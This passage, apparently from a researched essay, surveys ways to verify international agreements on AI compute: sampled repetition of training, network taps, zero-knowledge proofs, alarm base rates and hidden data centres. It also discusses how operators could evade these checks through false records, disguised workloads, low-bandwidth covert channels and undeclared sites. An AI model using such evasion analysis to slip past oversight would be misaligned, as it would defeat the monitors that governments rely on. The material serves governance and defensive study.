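Shavit's 2023 scheme applied this idea to training, and more recent designs work out the details. *SciCheck* (2026) divides a training run into segments. For each one, the operator commits to the weights at the start, the data used and the weights at the end. A random number generated after the commitment determines which segments are repeated, so the operator can't know in advance which ones to prepare. If the operator had faked 100 of 1,000 segments, repeating 30 would have a 96% chance (1 − 0.9^30) of including a fake and would take about 3% of the original computation.

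In *OVIG* (2026), a committee repeats segments of the training run, and the company that trained the model gets paid only if every sampled segment passes. *Training Witnesses* (2026) adds checks that each step starts from the weights where the previous one ended, and that the training algorithm is the one declared beforehand. The checker sees far more than a sensor could. Scher and Thiergart (2025) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that repeating part of a training run can verify practically every property of it, including the model's design and its data, because the operator hands over the complete record.

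Repeating a calculation may not give exactly the same answer, even if everyone is honest. Computers round numbers, so the order of addition matters. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each sum rounds back down, but adding 0.4 + 0.4 first and then 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. GPUs split long sums among thousands of small processors, and the order can vary. *SciCheck* therefore accepts small differences, which it measures relative to how far the weights moved during the segment.

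Tolerating differences leaves room for cheating, so exact repetition would be better. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) built software that reproduces language-model inference bit for bit, even on a different type of GPU. The operator only has to log details such as the software version and how many requests the chip processed together. Training is harder to repeat exactly because the operator has to control the order of calculations in advance. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) reports that this slowed training on eight H100s by 1.6% to 8.2%. For one common way of dividing a large model among chips, existing methods for controlling this order cut communication speed by 64% to 89%.

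A cheater might also construct a false record that passes the spot checks. Baker and colleagues list possible defences, such as starting from verifiably random weights, training on the data in a verifiably random order, and testing whether the model has memorised the data it has just seen. They say that these defences have had only limited testing and that new attacks remain possible. Random ordering also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own data during training. The verifier again relies on defences against attacks that somebody has already thought of, although a false record has to satisfy many more conditions than a disguised power signal does.

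Correct records also can't show that the operator has handed over all of them. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the time the chips were running with the time the declared work should have taken. Suppose 2,900 chips ran for 100 days, or 6.96 million chip-hours, and the operator declares one training run of 10^25 operations. If the verifier assumes that the chips reached 50% of an H100's advertised peak, the declared run accounts for only 5.6 million chip-hours. The other 19% could have gone to a secret job, or the operator could be honest and its chips could have run at 40% of their peak, as in the earlier examples. If the verifier assumes a lower speed to avoid accusing honest operators, a cheater whose chips run faster can use the extra chip-hours for undeclared work.

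### Caught or too small to matter

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) probably has the most complete design for a treaty. The paper is a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. The design assumes that two rival governments trust neither each other nor each other's chips, and it is meant to make evasion "very likely to be caught, or too small to be consequential".

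In this design, the verifier fits *network taps*, devices that copy the traffic on a cable, to the links between the AI servers and the outside world. The taps hash all the traffic and send only the hashes to the verifier. The operator keeps the original data and a log of which jobs it belongs to. When the verifier picks some hashes, the matching data goes to a sealed room inside the operator's own data centre. At least three small computer clusters, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, repeat the work and compare their answers. A result leaves the room only if the clusters agree, and by default it contains no more than the hashes that passed the check. The operator receives a copy of everything that leaves, through a fibre-optic splitter simple enough for both sides to inspect.

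As in Shavit's scheme, the number of checks needed doesn't depend on fleet size. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,000 checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. In a fleet of 200,000 chips, 0.1% is 200 chips, which would perform about 7 × 10^23 operations in 100 days, less than a tenth of the EU's threshold. These figures assume that the share of false records matches the share of chips, and that checking a false record always exposes it. How many checks are enough also depends on how much hidden computation would matter, a question Cankaya leaves open and asks readers to help answer.

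The taps make it hard to get the results of a secret job out, since all outgoing traffic should be explainable by the declared work, but they don't stop anyone from running one. Cankaya thinks keeping secret channels below kilobits per second is much more achievable than eliminating them. At one kilobit a second, the 900-billion-parameter model from the earlier smuggling example would take about 228 years to send out. But that is also 125 characters a second, faster than anyone can read, so a secret model that stayed inside could still send out a steady stream of text. Whether a channel is too small to matter therefore depends on whether the agreement is meant to prevent someone from gaining a lead through secret training or from secretly using a model already there.

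Inference is easier to monitor this way than training. A group of a few hundred chips can serve a model by itself, so the verifier needs to tap only the links in and out of that group. A training run may spread across a whole cluster, so the verifier would have to tap either the links in and out of the entire cluster or the much faster links inside it. Monitoring inference might be enough at a site where an agreement forbids training, because all the declared AI work there would be inference.

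### Zero-knowledge proofs

The sealed room is the most delicate part of Cankaya's design because the verifier's computers would handle the operator's secrets there. A *zero-knowledge proof* could replace the room. This cryptographic method convinces someone that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. For example, an operator could prove that the model with a certain hash gave a certain answer to a prompt while keeping the weights secret.

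Such proofs work for inference but are slow. Cankaya cites zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a single forward pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters. The pass itself takes about 5 × 10^13 operations, which that chip can do in well under a second. Proving only a random sample of requests makes the method practical. Cankaya calculates that if 100 GPUs in a fleet of 200,000 were reserved for proving randomly chosen requests, a day without a failed proof would give 95% confidence that less than 0.028% of requests broke the rules. A model 100 times larger might need 1,000 GPUs for the same confidence.

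Proofs of training are further from practical use. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that one system takes about 250 seconds to prove a single fine-tuning step on a 13-billion-parameter model, and that step trains only a small set of added weights. They also cite Baker and colleagues' estimate that proving a training run would multiply the computation required by about 500,000. A developer that needed 100 days to train a model would need more than 100,000 years to prove the run on the same chips.

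Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that this cost comes from trying to prove everything. In their plan, the developer commits to intermediate results throughout the run, network taps provide an independent record, and the developer proves only randomly chosen parts of the calculation. They estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the developer's training costs, excluding the proofs themselves, and that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months from June 2026. They have not measured whether the plan meets their performance targets, and they list thirteen open problems. The plan also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, runs spread over several data centres, or models that send each token through only part of the network. Many leading models use at least one of these, so the word "possible" in the paper's title is a forecast about what the plan will be able to do.

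*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by proving a property of the finished model instead. The developer commits to the weights, an auditor then chooses some test text, and the developer proves how well the model predicts it. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the main operations take 131 seconds to prove and less than half a second to check, however long the training lasted. An auditor could use this proof to confirm a claim about the model's abilities or safety, but not to enforce a compute threshold, because it doesn't show how much compute went into training.

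### What exists so far

| Component | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| One-class check of declared work | Tested on one GPU with a small model |
| Sampled repetition of training | Protocols published; limited tests against false records |
| Exact repetition of inference | Working software, not yet optimised for speed |
| Network taps for two distrustful states | Specified but not built; ordinary taps are in commercial use |
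| Sealed room with rival computers | Designed |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of inference | Demonstrated with 13 billion parameters |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of a full large training run | Designed, with performance targets nobody has measured |

The taps are probably the unbuilt part closest to being ready. Cankaya mentions that Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange, already uses 60 devices to capture and timestamp its network traffic. A treaty version would also have to remove messages hidden in the format or timing of the traffic, without requiring either side to trust the other's processors. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) specify such a device in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, and expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The paper doesn't cover how to repeat the work or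 search for undeclared data centres.

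## What an alarm proves and what other checks add

A verifier may look for training or compare a chip's activity with declared work. In either case, how much it should believe an alarm depends on the detector's error rates and on the *base rate*, the share of monitored work that really is training.

### How often an alarm is right

As an illustration, take Rahman and Tajdari's detection rate of 98.9% and false alarm rate of 3.06%, and suppose that one window in 100 shows training. Out of 10,000 windows:

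- 100 show training, and the detector flags 99 of them.
- 9,900 show other work, and the detector wrongly flags 303 of them.

So 99 of the 402 flagged windows, or about 25%, contain training. The detector is accurate, but other work is so much more common than training that even a low error rate produces more false alarms than correct flags. The share of flags that are correct would rise to 97% if half of the windows contained training, and fall to 3% if one in 1,000 did. Real sites could fall anywhere in this range, since an AI company may train models all day, while a site under an agreed pause should do no training.

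The calculation is quicker in odds. Each flag multiplies the odds of training by 98.9 ÷ 3.06, or about 32, so odds of 1 to 99 become roughly 1 to 3. If the 98.9% detection rate applies, an unflagged window divides the odds by about 88. But against the disguise that the detector caught 42.6% of the time, an unflagged window lowers the chance of training only from 1% to 0.6%.

The detector's probabilities need a similar correction, because Rahman and Tajdari gave training and other work equal weight when they fitted their classifier. If the classifier gives a 90% probability of training, the odds are 9 to 1 where half of the windows are training. Where only one window in 100 is training, the odds fall to 9 to 99, or about an 8% chance.

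### Alarms from thousands of chips

Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours on one GPU. At that rate, the verifier would get about 1,100 false alarms an hour from 10,000 GPUs if nobody pooled them. If each took ten minutes to check, about 190 people would have to be working at all times. These figures are only an illustration because they rest on a single alarm. The usual 95% interval for the rate gives a total of between about 30 and 6,300 an hour.

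One remedy is to pool results over time. Kimpson's monitor already does this on each chip by requiring flags in three of five consecutive windows. If Rahman and Tajdari's detector used the same rule and its errors were independent, its false alarm rate would fall from 3.06% to about 0.03%. If one period in 100 showed training, 97% of alarms would then be correct, up from 25%. But errors on the same job are unlikely to be independent. If a customer's program resembles training, the detector may well flag it all day, and checking more windows won't help.

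The verifier can also pool results across chips. On a site with 10,000 chips and no training, the detector would wrongly flag about 306 at any moment. If errors were independent, the count would usually stay within 35 of that. If 100 of the chips were training, the count would rise to about 402. Each flag would have only a 25% chance of being right, but chance alone would be very unlikely to produce that total. A training run near the EU's threshold, using 2,900 of the chips, would push the total above 3,000.

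Pooling across chips has two weaknesses. The first is that the usual number of false alarms can change for innocent reasons. If a new version of popular inference software raised the false alarm rate from 3.06% to 4.02%, the total would also be 402. The second is that all the chips in a large training run do much the same work, so the detector's misses may not be independent. If it caught a disguise 42.6% of the time on each chip independently, a run on 2,900 chips would still be obvious. But if the disguise works on one chip because of the kind of model being trained, it may work on all 2,900.

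### From an alarm to a finding

How sure the verifier should be depends on what it will do next. If a regulator considers missing a violation 49 times as bad as asking a company a needless question, it should ask whenever the chance of a violation is above 2%. A cloud provider that worries more about annoying customers might consider a miss only four times as bad, and wait until the chance is above 20%. A formal finding of breach requires more certainty, because a false finding is worse than a missed violation. If it would be nine times as bad, the verifier should be at least 90% sure.

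The same detector can therefore have several alarm thresholds, with the lowest triggering only a request for an explanation. If the explanation isn't enough, the verifier can ask for records and check a sample of them. Suppose honest operators pass this check 95% of the time and cheats pass it 10% of the time. A pass then lowers the chance of training from 25% after the flag to about 3%, and a failure raises it to about 85%. An 85% chance would justify an inspection, but not yet a finding of breach under the 90% rule.

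Baker and colleagues describe similar steps for handling ambiguous evidence under a treaty. The verifier first asks for clarification, preferably through a standing commission of experts like those in past arms control agreements. It can then investigate the suspicious site more closely, for example by sampling more of its chips or interviewing more of its staff. This takes up the operator's time, which gives the operator a reason to keep good records. If doubts remain, the verifier can ask for more detailed test results, or for more people to see the operator's confidential declarations, starting with the operator's own employees.

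In an extreme case, the verifier could demand that the operator switch off some or all of its chips during the investigation. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, idling 29,000 chips would cost about $1.4 million a day, so a few flagged windows would hardly justify it. Baker and colleagues also suggest partial penalties to deter an operator from committing many small violations that are each too ambiguous to punish.

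An operator may refuse to cooperate. Baker and colleagues suggest either presuming that a refusal indicates a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or making refusal itself a violation. The second option seems easier to defend because the verifier doesn't have to claim that any training took place. Under either option, the parties need to agree beforehand on what the verifier may ask for, so that an operator can refuse broad, speculative requests without penalty.

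Some responses could be automatic. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) considers sealed data centres in shipping containers, which a military could move around without revealing their location. If a container lost contact for more than a set number of seconds, the owner would have to bring it in for reinspection, so nobody would need to decide whether the silence was suspicious.

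### Data centres the verifier doesn't know about

Every alarm so far has come from a chip the verifier was monitoring. A detector can't help with undeclared work in a data centre that nobody has found, so the verifier needs other ways to look for such data centres.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data centre must be for outsiders not to notice it. A site with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, which looks odd on a small building. A site with 1,000 can use the same sort of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container. One program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed every site below that.

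Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites with at least 10,000 H100s are mostly detectable if nobody hides them, though they acknowledge that the figure rests on a single analysis. That many chips could pass the EU's compute threshold in 29 days. If owners do hide their sites, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret ones with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

Another check is to trace chips to their owners. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. That is more than 30 times as many as the 29,000-chip run needs. New chips are easier to trace because a handful of companies make them and their key components. The problem of untraced older chips would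 last for years and shrink only as those chips wore out or became obsolete.

Hidden sites also limit how much a better detector helps. Suppose a verifier has a 99% chance of catching secret training in known data centres and a 40% chance of finding a hidden one. A cheat who can afford either will build the hidden site and have a 60% chance of going undetected. Raising the 99% to 99.9% would not change those odds. Baker and colleagues argue more generally that a verification system is roughly as strong as its weakest part. They add that a cheat might combine several small violations in different places.

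### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification to avoid depending on one method. In principle, each layer could cover both declared and undeclared uses by itself.

| Layer | How it works | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip security features | Chips keep trustworthy records of what they run | Most detailed view | Current chips may be insecure |
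| Network taps | Devices copy traffic between chips for comparison with declared work | Can fit existing chips | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power and other readings show whether declared work accounts for all activity | Can fit existing chips | Sizeable margin of error |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations confidentially | Simple and nearly ready | Depends on how many people know, and on their loyalty |
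| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Simple, with precedents | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepts and hacking | May not need cooperation | Other countries can't easily check the evidence |

Baker and colleagues list workload classification among 15 supplementary methods, not among their six layers, because telling training from inference is too coarse to check most rules on models, data and code. Rahman and Tajdari, by contrast, present their results as evidence for the chip-based layer. Higher accuracy doesn't remove this objection, because even a perfectly accurate detector would only tell training from inference. Baker and colleagues do say that if a rule covers only AI development, classification could show which compute needs closer inspection, although it would miss inference that produces training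 data.

If each of the six layers had an independent 50% chance of catching a violation, at least one would catch it 98.4% of the time. If one weakness defeated three of them, that chance would fall to 87.5%. Baker and colleagues give the example of training spread over thousands of consumer devices, which would undermine all three technical layers because they concentrate on AI chips. Network taps and analog sensors may also rely on the same trusted computers for analysis, so anyone who corrupted those computers could defeat both.

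Whistleblowing, interviews and some intelligence work all depend on people, so they can fail together too. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 to its Gemini models. If each of 300 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 95%. With 20 people, it would be 18%. A government could weaken all three layers at once by keeping the team small, choosing loyal staff and watching them closely. AI systems that take over engineering work could shrink the team further.

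Different kinds of checks can also strengthen each other. Someone who wants to defeat a chip's security features may need specialists to find a flaw, technicians to tamper with the hardware or employees at the manufacturer to change the design, and any of these people could reveal the plan. So the most useful combinations probably pair a technical check with a human one, since they are less likely to share a weakness than two devices fitted to the same server.

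Harack and colleagues recommend several parallel streams of evidence, but warn that complex combinations of cryptographic systems can fail in new ways. For instance, inspectors might need an encryption key to check a record of network traffic. If the operator used the same key to establish that its hardware was genuine, revealing it would undermine the hardware's security. Harack and colleagues suggest using a separate key for each job. They conclude that states can't yet verify rules on data-centre computation, but could after five years of serious effort.

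### How good verification has to be

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed on-site inspections. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

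A good chance of detecting a violation that matters, early enough to respond, is a more reasonable standard than certainty, which verification has never provided and won't provide for AI. To apply this standard, the parties need to agree on what size of violation matters, how likely detection should be and how early it must come.

A verifier is less likely to catch a shorter training run before it ends. Suppose a verifier has an independent 20% chance each week of discovering a secret run. A run to 10^26 operations on 29,000 chips lasts about 14 weeks, so the chance of finding it before it ends is about 96%. The same run on 100,000 chips lasts about four weeks, and the chance falls to 59%. Daley notes that detection after someone has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning, and therefore wants monitoring during training, a quick way to challenge suspicious activity,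 and agreed consequences that start with measures such as extra inspections.

How high the chance of detection should be depends on what the potential cheat stands to gain, as in Gan's model of a pause. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) calls the detection goal largely a political decision, and adds the penalty for getting caught to the evader's calculation. If the gain is twice the penalty, the chance of detection has to be at least two-thirds to deter cheating. Doubling the penalty would lower that to a half, so a tougher penalty can partly make up for a weaker detector, provided the evader believes the other parties will impose it.

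*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews the record of three types of nuclear agreement. An early inspection system under the Non-Proliferation Treaty concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Governments strengthened the system because Iraq had come close to building a weapon despite inspections. Monitoring only declared data centres would repeat the early system's mistake.

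The strongest systems for each type of agreement have had no known major failures. That is encouraging, but Baker counts at most a few known attempts at serious violations. If a system caught three out of three attempts, its true detection rate could still be as low as 37%, which would produce that record about 5% of the time. The record also omits any violations that nobody discovered.

Baker nevertheless thinks that, given enough preparation, the main foreseeable problems of verifying AI treaties through chips could become as manageable as those of verifying nuclear treaties. All the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union, for instance, inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. Baker therefore recommends starting with an incomplete system that has the legal authority to expand. For training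 detection, that might mean monitoring a few willing data centres first.

The comparison with nuclear weapons has limits. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how inspectors under a 1987 missile treaty used neutron readings to tell one type of missile from another. Trained experts could independently check those readings against objective standards. No comparable method can identify a harmful AI system before it does harm. A training detector also makes a physical measurement, but the activity it measures is usually harmless. Operators can also change their software much faster than countries can redesign their missiles.

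Daley also points out that better verification can make an agreement harder to reach. Data that shows whether a company is complying may also reveal how quickly its country can assemble chips for a military project, and better analysis extracts more of both kinds of information. The inspected side responds by sharing less, which leaves more uncertainty, and opponents of the agreement use that uncertainty to demand more intrusive checks. Some of their objections will be sound, but others will be political objections presented as engineering requirements.

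Daley proposes slowing this cycle with systems that separate evidence of compliance from other secrets and let the inspected side check the data collected. Daley also wants the parties to test evasion claims under conditions agreed beforehand, have the results independently replicated, and publish uncertainty ranges but not the methods. These proposals assume that both countries want an agreement. If one of them expects a lead in AI to give it a lasting advantage, it may object to its rival having early warning, and better sensors won't remove that objection.

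In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) also draw on past cooperation. They describe three potentially complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and say the available mechanisms vary in maturity. They think practical arrangements acceptable to both countries will require more research and testing, involving public authorities and industry.

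Some of that testing could begin before a treaty exists. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's verification system. Daley considers this a useful precedent but far too slow for AI, and suggests short rounds of testing that could start as parallel national or unofficial exercises.
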